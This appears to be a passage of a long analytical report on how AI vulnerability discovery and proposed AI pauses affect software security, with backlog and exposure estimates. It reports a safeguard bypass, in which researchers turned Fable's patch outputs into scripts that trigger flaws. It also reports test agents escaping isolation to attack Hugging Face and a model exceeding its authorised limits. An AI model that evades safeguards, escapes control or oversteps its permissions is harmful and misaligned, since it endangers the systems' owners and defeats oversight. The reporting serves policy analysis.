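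Then one AI search found 271 more vulnerabilities in Firefox. AI also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that must have been there for most of Ozment and Schechter's study. These findings are consistent with the earlier work, because the number of flaws can fall and still be large. But reports may be falling only because people are running out of flaws they know how to find, and a better search method can reveal many more.

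### Sparse or dense

The same question came up in a debate over whether American intelligence agencies should keep flaws secret or have them fixed. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014), Schneier wrote that the answer depends on how common flaws are. If they are sparse, each fix makes software noticeably safer. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different flaws, so fixing the ones Americans find does little to stop the Chinese. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others. The security analyst Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the US government to corner the world market in them and have them all fixed.

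Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) gives a third answer, that fixing flaws in a heavily searched project such as OpenSSL or Chrome does leave fewer for attackers, because flaws there are sparse. It also argues that there is an enormous amount of other code, which changes quickly and keeps gaining flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues instead that any modern software in use always has more flaws to find.

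Estimates of how many flaws software contains vary too widely to settle whether fixing more leaves fewer for attackers. OpenBSD had an average of 6.6 reported flaws per million lines. In ;login:, a magazine for system administrators, Geer cites a figure from the security firm Veracode that works out to 100 per million. Google's historical figure for memory errors alone in Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million. A program of 10 million lines would have 66 flaws on the first estimate, 1,000 on the second and 10,000 on the third. Fixing 500 would remove half of them if the second is right, but only 5% if the third is. Much of the difference must come from what people counted and how hard they searched, so one project's density isn't a reliable estimate of another's.

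Errata Security's answer seems the best of these, though whether flaws are "sparse" depends on the searcher's tools. It implies that fixing a flaw in a small, stable, thoroughly searched library does more to deplete the supply of flaws than fixing one in a large program that changes every day.

Geer also cites Dave Aitel's argument that people who can turn flaws into weapons are scarcer than the flaws themselves. If so, many flaws did little harm in the past because nobody had the time or skill to exploit them. Because Mythos Preview can write exploits, this shortage now protects people less, and fixing those flaws is worth more.

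### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery means independently finding a flaw that someone else has already found. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for at least two years before two teams found it within days of each other. If rediscovery is common, fixing a flaw probably takes it away from someone else who would have found it, but if it's rare, the fix may remove a flaw that no attacker would ever have used.

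Estimates of how often it happens usually come from two 2017 studies. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues) presents both sets of results, but its Harvard results are an early version. The table uses the corrected figures from *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017).

| | RAND | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207, held secretly by one private group | More than 2,600, reported to developers |
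| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else finds the flaw and it becomes public | Two different parties report the flaw |
| Main result | 5.7% a year | 12.7% overall |
| Range | Under 1% in the first 90 days | 10.8% (Chrome) to 21.9% (Android) |

Harvard's first version, described in Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* in July 2017, reported that people independently found 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year. When the researchers checked the Chrome records by hand, they found that many of the "duplicates" came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Removing these and correcting the Firefox data lowered the figure to 12.7%.

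The remaining gap between the studies is mostly because they measured different things. RAND's figure is a yearly rate, and at 5.7% a year, other people would find about a third of the flaws within seven years. The Intercept (2017) reports that the same data gave 40% when analysed another way, and RAND warns in its slides that the choice of time interval makes a large difference.

The two studies also covered different kinds of flaws. RAND's flaws came from a group that developed exploits and kept them secret, and the flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years. Such a group has good reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. The Harvard flaws were in popular products, and most of the makers reward people for reporting flaws, so many people were looking in the same places. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Developers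 were also fixing these flaws, which presumably prevented some later rediscoveries.

Neither study measures how often attackers secretly find the same flaws as defenders. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's study, which counts a rediscovery only if it became public. It also applies to Harvard's, because spies don't report the flaws they find. The figures also include rediscoveries by honest researchers, which do no harm.

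As a rough guide, 1,000 fixes would remove between 57 and 127 flaws that someone else would also have found. The lower figure counts flaws that would have been made public within a year, and the higher one counts flaws that would have been reported. Some of the people who found them would have been attackers. With r at 12.7%, Rescorla's formula favours reporting a flaw only if secret attacks would do nearly seven times as much damage as public ones. That seems to weigh against disclosing an average flaw, but r is much higher for a flaw that several people have just found.

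RAND's slides give two possible explanations for a low rediscovery rate. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. Fixing more flaws would barely reduce the supply in the first case but could reduce it a lot in the second.

### Whether shared AI models raise the chance

In 2017, the people searching for flaws had different habits. Many searchers now use the same few models, often with similar instructions, and the models start with the code that looks most dangerous, so searchers should find the same flaws more often.

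There are signs that fixing more flaws leaves fewer for attackers, because different people often find the same ones. Several researchers using AI often find the same Linux kernel flaw within a day. OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified vulnerable code that matched four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small program that handles addresses on many home and office networks. These examples were selected, however, so they don't show how often such overlap occurs. Of the 97 findings that testers assessed from Anthropic's open-source scanner, 11% were real but already known. That share is about the same as the Harvard rate from before language models, but the 11% excludes flaws that other people had found and not disclosed.

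A higher overlap would make each installed fix more valuable, because attackers with the same model would probably have found that flaw. It would also make delay more dangerous. In early November Anthropic's dashboard showed 4,458 reported flaws with no recorded fix. Other people would find about 570 of them at the Harvard rate, or about 2,200 if shared models raised the rate to 50%.

### Who gains when both sides search more

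Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers can gain at first and lose later. Finding software flaws is one of their examples, and a simplified calculation shows why this can happen.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, independently. If each side finds 10%, the attackers find 100 flaws, but the defenders have found and fixed about 10 of those, leaving 90 that attackers can use. If each side finds 90%, the attackers find 900, but the defenders have found and fixed 810 of those, which also leaves 90. If the share is between 10% and 90%, more than 90 usable flaws remain. The last column assumes that fixes are installed for only half of the flaws defenders find.

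| Share each side finds | Usable flaws, all finds fixed | Usable flaws, half fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 30% | 210 | 255 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 70% | 210 | 455 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, easier searching helps attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. If defenders fix only half of what they find, every improvement in searching leaves attackers with more flaws to use. Good discovery tools are therefore not enough for defenders to win in the long run, and Anthropic's dashboard recorded fixes for only 12% of its reports.

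The calculation leaves out some important factors. New flaws keep appearing. If attackers and defenders use the same models, they are more likely to find the same flaws, which helps defenders if they fix those flaws first. Large companies may also have better models and more computing time than most attackers. But an attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws to get in, so reducing their number from 250 to 90 might not protect a particular hospital at all.

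Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, models the discovery of flaws and the race between patching and exploitation that begins when a fix comes out. For example, 1,000 computers might need an update, with owners updating half of the remaining ones every 30 days. If attackers have an exploit after four days, the computers will spend a total of about 39,000 days exposed to it. If AI gives attackers the exploit immediately, the total rises by 10%, to about 43,000. If the exploit still takes four days but owners update half of the remaining computers every 15 days, the total falls to about 18,000. In this example, faster installation reduces exposure much more than faster exploits increase it, because most of the exposure comes from computers that stay out of date for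 weeks.

### Whether repeated scans find less

If AI is using up the supply of flaws, a second scan of the same code should find fewer. So far the published counts mostly can't show whether this is happening, because the tools keep improving between scans. Mythos found many flaws in Firefox that the earlier search with Opus 4.6 had missed, but that count doesn't show how many Mythos missed. Similarly, Aisle's system found twelve flaws in OpenSSL after Google's AI-written harness had found one.

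A cleaner test would run one model with a fixed budget, fix the flaws it found, and run it again with the same budget on the repaired code. If the second run found almost nothing, the model would have reached its limit, which would show how much defenders can do with the model they have. A stronger model might still find many more flaws, and running it on the same repaired code would show what defenders are missing.

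Geer (2015), in *For Good Measure*, urged people who measure security to borrow techniques from other fields. One candidate is the method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish are in a second catch. For software, suppose one scan finds 100 flaws and an independent scan of the same code finds 80, including 20 that the first scan found. The second scan found a fifth of the first scan's flaws, so it probably found about a fifth of all flaws, which puts the total at around 400. If the scans had 60 flaws in common, the estimate would be only about 133.

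Two scans by related models aren't independent, because they tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Comparing them therefore gives too low an estimate of the total number of flaws. A project could get a more reliable estimate by comparing an AI scan with flaws that fuzzers or people have found, though even those methods miss some of the same flaws.

### Flaws in code that AI writes

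AI can also add to the stock of flaws. Suppose searchers find and fix 2% of a program's remaining flaws each month, about the rate implied by Rescorla's 2.8-year half-life. If programmers introduce 10 new ones a month, the stock will settle at 500, because 2% of 500 is 10. Doubling the search rate to 4% brings the stock down to 250. But if AI coding tools also double the number of new flaws to 20 a month, the stock returns to 500.

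Patches also introduce a few new flaws. In 1Password's study of AI-written patches, about 48% removed the original flaw and 4.5% introduced a new one. Installing 1,000 such patches would remove about 484 flaws and add at least 45, so the total would still fall by roughly 440. This estimate is only rough, because the study's grading was weak and the vulnerabilities it tested were unusually hard.

The larger risk may be the amount of new code. Claude wrote the Rust version of Bun, more than half a million lines, in 11 days. OpenBSD's developers typically changed or added about 750,000 lines in six months. Even if AI-written code has no more flaws per line than human code, writing it many times faster could add flaws faster than maintainers can remove them. Bun is a poor example of that danger because its new code replaced old code.

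More code doesn't always mean proportionally more flaws. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link between how much code changed in an OpenBSD version and how many flaws people found in it, but they compared only eight versions. The kind of code seemed to matter. The version with the most reported flaws per line had added OpenSSL and another program for secure connections, which attract attackers and researchers.

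Developers can also keep some new flaws out of released software by running the same models on the code first, as Google does with Chrome.

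## What a pause would stop and what it would leave running

Google's daily scans of Chrome use models that Google already has, so they could carry on if every company stopped training new ones tomorrow. They would stop if a government banned the use of AI to search for vulnerabilities. People describe both as slowing AI, along with two other measures:

- A training halt stops companies from making more capable models.
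- Withholding lets a company finish a model but keeps it from the public. The company and selected partners may still use it, as they did with Mythos Preview.
- A computing cap limits the computing power that companies may use, either to train a model or for all their AI work.
- A use restriction switches off existing models or makes them refuse certain requests.

| | Training halt | Withholding | Cap on all AI computing | Use restriction |
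|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Continues with today's models | Continues; only partners get the new model | Fewer attempts per program | Stops, or moves to other models |
| Triage | Continues | Continues | Mostly continues | Continues by hand |
| Fixing | Continues with today's error rate | Continues; partners may get better drafts | Mostly continues | Continues by hand |
| Installing | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
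| Translating | Continues, but harder programs may have to wait | Continues; partners can try harder programs | Large programs take longer | Depends on which requests it covers |

A training halt would set back the search for vulnerabilities the most. Defenders would keep their present models but miss the next one, which might find two to four times as many vulnerabilities with the same tools. The halt would have little effect on triage, because maintainers' time already limits it. Translation could continue for programs with test suites as good as Bun's, but a reliable translation of an ordinary C program might have to wait for a better model.

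The effect of a pause depends heavily on whether it covers further training of existing models. The AI commentator thezvi notes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that AISI found a substantial gap between the early Mythos Preview it first tested and the final version. A pause that covered existing models would stop that kind of improvement, while one limited to new and larger models would allow it.

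When a company withholds a model, people who never use it can still benefit. For example, anyone who installs a fix that came from Anthropic's searches of open-source code is safer. Owners of private code lose more. If a bank writes its own payment software and keeps the code private, only the bank can search it, so it has to wait for the model. Many companies would not have used the model soon anyway. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models already available to them.

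A use restriction could affect defenders the day it takes effect, because it would take away tools they already rely on. They could switch to an open-weight model, since no company can turn off a downloaded copy. Translating C code into Rust might escape a restriction on security work, because the request need not mention vulnerabilities.

### Getting more from the same model

An agent's search is partly a matter of luck, so running it again can find something new. If one run has a chance p of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of n independent runs finds it is

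1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance in one run | 50 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

During a training halt, engineers could still raise p by giving the model better tools, as Project Zero did with Naptime. They could also raise n by spending more, or by making each run cheaper, for example with more efficient software or newer chips, so that the budget for 50 runs pays for 100.

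The formula overestimates the benefit of repeated runs, because a model tends to miss the same flaws each time. Without tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on Meta's buffer-overflow tests in one attempt. If every test had been equally hard, it would have scored about 0.33 in twenty attempts, but it scored only 0.20. It probably had almost no chance on some of the tests, however often it tried. A stronger model might have a 2% or 10% chance on some of those, and a pause on training would delay that improvement.

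A person or a tool also has to check the results. thezvi thinks that if a model can do a task at all, engineers can probably get it to do the task reliably, provided they can validate the answer. They can do that for memory errors, but for flaws like the one in wolfSSL, a person may have to read a hundred sets of claims from a hundred runs.

A cap on training runs would not restrict this work and might free chips for it. A cap on all AI computing would reduce n, the number of runs a defender can make. If a defender could make only 50 runs instead of 100, the chance of finding a flaw that each run has a 2% chance of catching would fall from 87% to 64%. For a flaw with a 10% chance per run, the drop would be negligible. The cap would therefore most hinder searches for difficult flaws and work on very large programs, including big translations like Bun's. It would affect patching much less,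 because drafting a patch takes very little computing.

A cap on the computing used for training might not hold models at their present level. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects the amount of computing needed to make a dangerous model to fall over time, and wants rules to eventually depend on what a model can do rather than on how much computing was used to train it. If Anthropic is right, companies could keep making somewhat better models under a fixed cap, including better ones for defenders.

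Some protection doesn't need AI. SC Media reports that Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, recommends giving each program only the access it needs, dividing networks into separate parts, and disconnecting the most sensitive systems from the internet. A hospital could use these measures to limit the damage from a flaw it hasn't patched yet. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say that many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI. They want organisations to measure their exposure, test how their systems hold up under attack, and recover faster. They also criticise the US government for cutting the resources of agencies such as CISA, which helps to protect critical infrastructure. Such cuts could delay protection whether or not there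 is a pause.

### What the proposals say about security

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter contains no exemptions. They mention security once, listing "develop security measures" among the reasons society may need "the option to buy time".

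That phrase could refer to repairing ordinary software, protecting AI companies from thieves, or keeping AI systems under control. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, read it in the last sense and objected that such measures would be futile against an AI that rapidly improves itself. In each sense, the signatories expected extra time to improve security, whereas the argument against a pause is that the extra time would weaken it.

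Amodei also gave cybersecurity as a reason to slow down. In his September essay, he worried that a more capable group of misbehaving AI agents could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Kelley called that "a huge leap", though she thought poorly controlled agents could run large botnets. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

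Amodei was more explicit on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. By itself, that rule wouldn't stop the company from using the model to search Firefox or Linux for flaws during the wait. Amodei also wants companies to have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, which could delay the next model.

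The bill closest to a training halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*, a Czech report, says the bill would ban AI of superhuman intelligence and suspend development of advanced models until a new federal regulator exists. Companies that evaded the ban could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. With penalties like these, a company might hesitate to train even an existing model further for security work unless the law clearly allowed it.

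Other proposals could take away models that defenders already use. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. The company's head of federal affairs, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, says the bill is meant to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model that has dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. The effect on defenders would depend on whether the court blocked the model for everyone or let vetted security teams keep using it. In early December, all of these were still proposals.

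President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is already in force. According to Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, it directs national security agencies to widen access to AI-enabled defence and sets up a voluntary process for working with developers on the security of their models. Ten days after the order, the government cut off access to two of the strongest models available for defensive work.

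### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for public use, while Anthropic reserved Mythos for trusted partners. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains.

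Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read their paper at Anthropic's request, describes it in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers gave Fable code that contained known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues. They then asked it to fix the code, and in several manual steps turned the output into scripts that tested the patches. These scripts have to trigger the flaw to show that the patch works, so an attacker could run them against an unpatched computer. Moussouris argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

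More than 100 security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They warned that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*). They also said that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 as alternatives. If these were close substitutes, most defenders lost little by switching for a few weeks. The experts did not estimate how many flaws defenders would miss by switching.

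The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable's users began to regain access the next day. Mythos returned more slowly outside the United States. BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban* reports that Canada's national cyber centre had received access to Mythos just over a week before the ban and had not confirmed its return when the ban ended. Australian agencies had not regained access in early July, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. Anthropic has since widened access, but the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

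Nobody seems to have measured whether the controls delayed any fixes. Anthropic's survey of its Glasswing partners gives one total for April to July, so it would not show a drop in June. A drop in discoveries might have delayed few fixes anyway, because maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

Part of the restriction remained after the ban ended. Anthropic added a safeguard that detects requests like the ones in the Amazon paper and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company said most coding work was unaffected, but the safeguard would flag slightly more harmless requests. It has not published how many of those requests came from people fixing software.

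Similarly, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers after officials judged the model to have comparable abilities, Fortune (2026) reports. The effect on defenders is unmeasured in this case too.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused the training run for its largest planned model, SMARTmania reports. OpenAI says it restarted the run on 28 August. Customers could still use existing models, so outside defenders could keep working. The pause could harm them only later, if it delayed the new model.

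In a wider pause in September, OpenAI was stopping other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Agents that look for flaws depend on tools, so this pause might have interrupted OpenAI's own ongoing searches for vulnerabilities. OpenAI has given no figures showing whether it did.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Defenders lost access to a new model, and there is no public estimate of what it would have found. But a hospital would have good reason to refuse an agent that might test systems without permission.

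Anthropic's delay is the clearest example of a training pause. The company has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the new model against theft and improve its behaviour, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He may extend the delay if progress is too slow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and partisan article, adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

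As of early December, the postponed training has not yet set defenders back, because the model would not have been ready by now anyway. Other companies may also fill the gap. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A delay at one company therefore delays defenders less than an industry-wide halt would, at least if they can switch to another company's models.

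### Hugging Face's open-weight fallback

Hugging Face tried to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic to analyse the July attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Its staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Information Age reports that GLM-5.2 contained the attacking agents when people could not.

This is the best-documented case in 2026 of a use restriction hindering defenders. The defenders were responding to an attack rather than repairing a flaw, but both kinds of work can involve requests that look like an attacker's. To understand an attack, a defender has to ask what the malicious code does and how it got in.

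Information Age does not say how long the refusals held up the response, so this case gives no measured delay either. Even a few hours could matter much more during a live attack than in a search for a 20-year-old flaw. Hugging Face had unusual expertise in running open models. A town water utility might have needed days to set one up, or might not have known that it could.

The fallback worked because GLM-5.2 was already available to download and no company could refuse a request to it. A law that also banned the use of open-weight models for security work would have taken it away from law-abiding defenders, while attackers could have kept using their copies.

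## How much protection would arrive later: a worked estimate

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much protection a pause would delay, so the one here is original, and some of its inputs are guesses. It assumes that the pause halts training but leaves today's models in use, and that a one-year halt delays every later model by a year.

### The backlog formula

Suppose maintainers know of B real flaws that they haven't fixed, and they fix m of them a month. If a better model came out today and found more flaws, those would join the back of the queue, and maintainers would reach them after clearing the backlog, in B/m months.

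Now suppose a pause keeps the model away for P months. If maintainers are still working through the old backlog when the model arrives, they will reach the new flaws no later than they would have anyway. If they finish the backlog first, they have to wait for the model. So the pause postpones useful discovery by at most

max(0, P − B/m) months

which means P − B/m, or zero if that is negative. This is a maximum because today's models would find some of the same flaws during the wait.

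The best public figure for B is 4,866. According to Poireault, VulnCheck counted that many flaws listed in Anthropic's ledger as reported to open-source maintainers but still unfixed on 2 November.

| Fixes per month | Backlog lasts | Delay from a 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 months | none | none | none |
| 300 | 16 months | none | none | 8 months |
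| 1,000 | 5 months | 1 month | 7 months | 19 months |

At 300 fixes a month, the backlog lasts about four months longer than a one-year pause, so the pause doesn't postpone any useful discovery. At 1,000 fixes a month, maintainers clear the backlog after five months and wait another seven for the pause to end. A one-year pause causes a delay only when maintainers make more than about 405 fixes a month. Using Anthropic's lower count of 4,458 unfixed reports changes no delay in the table by more than a month and a half.

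### How many flaws maintainers fix in a month

Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and shows many fixes late, so the ledger's recent growth can't serve as m. According to VulnCheck, it gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. At that pace, maintainers would need roughly 50 years to clear the backlog. Anthropic's dashboard gained 208 fixes over about the same period. Garrity keeps a separate list, compiled from CVE records, GitHub advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. By November he had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes on the ledger.

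The dashboard gives a better value for m. It showed 97 fixes on 22 May, 421 in early September and 629 on 2 November. That is roughly 100 a month in both periods, although the number of reports more than tripled. At 100 a month, the backlog would take four years to clear. The true rate is probably higher, because some fixes go unrecorded and many of the reports were recent.

Fixing 1,000 flaws a month is close to a best case for maintainers, and even 300 is three times the recorded rate. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw. Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, so if each of them finished a fix every two weeks, they would fix nearly 1,500 a month. But that would require every project to have flaws left to fix and somebody always working on them, and some maintainers have already asked Anthropic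 to slow down.

B is also uncertain, because Anthropic sent nearly two thirds of its reports without an independent check. If half of those needed no fix, B would fall to about 3,300. At 300 fixes a month, a one-year pause would then cause a delay of about a month.

But the backlog is still growing. Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 650 a month between May and November. If today's models kept adding that many reports during a pause, maintainers who fixed 1,000 flaws a month would shrink the backlog by only 350 a month, so it would last 14 months and the seven-month delay would disappear. Anthropic also had about 28,000 possible flaws that outside firms hadn't reviewed and it hadn't reported to maintainers. Many may be duplicates or mistakes, but some will be added to the backlog.

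A bigger problem is that the formula treats all maintainers as one team. Suppose two projects each fix five flaws a month, and one has 100 flaws waiting while the other has none. Together they have ten months of work, so the formula gives a delay of two months for a one-year pause. But the people on one project usually can't repair the other's code. The first project has 20 months of work and isn't delayed, while the second may be delayed by the full 12 months. So a pause could delay some projects even if the total backlog were very large.

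### If better models also speed up repairs

The formula assumes that maintainers fix flaws at the same rate with or without a pause. Suppose instead that they fix 300 a month now, and that a better model due in six months would double the rate.

| | First six months | Second six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1,800 | 3,600 | 5,400 |
| One-year pause | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |

The pause results in 1,800 fewer fixes, or six months' work at the old rate, even though the formula gives no delay in discovery. This shortfall would keep growing until the better model arrived or maintainers ran out of known flaws.

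Doubling is probably too generous an estimate, at least for patches. In Team Atlanta's tests, about a year of progress would have saved reviewers roughly a fifth of their reading. If maintainers did nothing but read patches, they could fix a quarter more vulnerabilities, or 375 a month, and the pause would delay 450 fixes, or six weeks' work. Better models might save more time on triage, by attaching working exploits to more of their reports.

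Maintainers could also get faster during a pause. Projects that sign up for Anthropic's free scanner can specify which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they want, according to Help Net Security. That should reduce the number of reports a maintainer like Stenberg has to reject. The scanner's unchecked reports also come without a mandatory 90-day deadline, so maintainers can deal with more urgent work first.

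Money might help more than either. If an average flaw took ten hours of skilled work at $150 an hour, clearing all 4,866 would cost about $7.3 million. The hours and the rate are guesses, but the total is less than the $12.5 million that technology companies granted in March for triage and repair. The Atlantic Council calls such commitments "a genuine start", but finding enough people who know the code may be harder than finding the money. Anthropic has since added a $35 million fund for open-source software, but it consists of credits for using Claude, which can't pay a maintainer's salary.

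### Serious flaws that jump the queue

When a report describes a way to take over any server that runs their software, maintainers will normally drop other work to fix it, however long their backlog is. Suppose a better model would find 20 such flaws a month that today's models miss. After a one-year pause, 240 flaws that maintainers would have fixed immediately would still be in the software.

The few flaws that attackers exploit could matter more than all the others. Attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. At that rate, about 100 of the 1,800 postponed fixes would be for flaws that attackers ever use. The rate for Anthropic's discoveries is much lower, with two of 442 CVEs exploited so far according to VulnCheck, and would reduce the estimate to about eight. That number will probably rise,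 since most of these flaws became public only this year. One of the two exploited flaws was in Ghost, a program for running websites and newsletters, and let a stranger read the site's database without logging in. Finding one more flaw like that would do more good than finding a hundred crashes in a rarely used file converter.

Claude has tended to overrate severity, though, so a maintainer who put every "critical" report first would still have a long queue. A better model would help here only if it also rated severity more accurately.

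### Who would wait, and for what

Large companies that search their own code would wait longest for new discoveries, because they have short backlogs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, so a backlog of that size would last it about a month, and a one-year pause could delay its next discoveries by up to 11 months. If the next model would have found another 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, those might stay in the browser for that extra time. Other large companies are slower, such as Microsoft, which struggled to clear its SharePoint bugs in May and said its monthly patches would keep getting larger for some time.

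Owners who have barely used today's models have less to lose from a pause, because they can quickly produce a backlog of findings to fix. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that two of the foundation's teams scanned 230 code repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5. The teams passed the findings to the projects that own the code, which were still making repairs when the foundation published its account.

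A pause could delay translation into Rust by its full length. No finished translations are waiting for approval, and today's models can't reliably translate a medium-sized C program without a very good test suite. If the next model could, a one-year pause would delay that work by a year, unless the maintainers would have refused the translation anyway.

The table gives rough judgements for a one-year training halt, using the figures above.

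| Software owner | Delay in finding flaws | Effect on repairs | Delay in translating C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company that searches its own code | Up to 11 months | Small | Up to 12 months |
| Open-source project with a long backlog | None, except for the gravest flaws | Loses 1.5 to 6 months' worth of fixes | Up to 12 months, if anyone has time to review it |
| Open-source project with no backlog | Up to 12 months | Small | Up to 12 months |
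| Company that has never scanned its private code | None until it has fixed what today's models find | Small at first | Up to 12 months |
| Hospital or water utility | Same as its suppliers' | Receives some fixes later, installs them no slower | Same as its suppliers' |

### Attackers would wait too

A pause also delays the models that attackers would use. The same example has 4,866 known flaws, 300 fixes a month and a better model due after six months. One measure of exposure is the flaw-month, which is one flaw left open for one month. With the pause, the year's total would be about 36,800 flaw-months. Without it, the total would be about 31,600, or 14% lower, if the new model doubled the repair rate.

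But without the pause, attackers would also get the better model and be more likely to exploit any flaw that was still unfixed. The table shows how many times more likely exploitation of a given flaw in a given month would have to be before the pause left people safer over the year.

| Effect of the new model on repairs | Attackers get it when defenders do | Attackers get it four months later |
|---|---|---|
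| A quarter more fixes | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Twice as many fixes | 1.7 times | 15 times |

The last figure is high because maintainers would have fixed nearly all the known flaws before attackers got the model. So the security case against a pause is strongest if better models greatly speed up repairs and defenders get those models first. It is weak if the models mainly help people write exploits, or if attackers get access straight away.

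Nobody has measured the real multiplier. Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits that a multiplier of 1.1 or 1.7 seems easy to reach, but a criminal also has to choose targets, get into their networks and make money from the attack. The calculation also treats every fix as if users installed it immediately, and it leaves out flaws that nobody has reported yet.

Today's models can find some of those unreported flaws, so both attackers and defenders could find them during a pause. If only a better model could find a flaw, attackers and defenders who rely on today's models will mostly miss it. Skilled human researchers, such as those at intelligence agencies, could still find it, as could anyone using AI from a developer that hadn't paused. With those exceptions, postponing the discovery of very well-hidden flaws does less harm than postponing repairs to known ones.

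### The adaptation buffer

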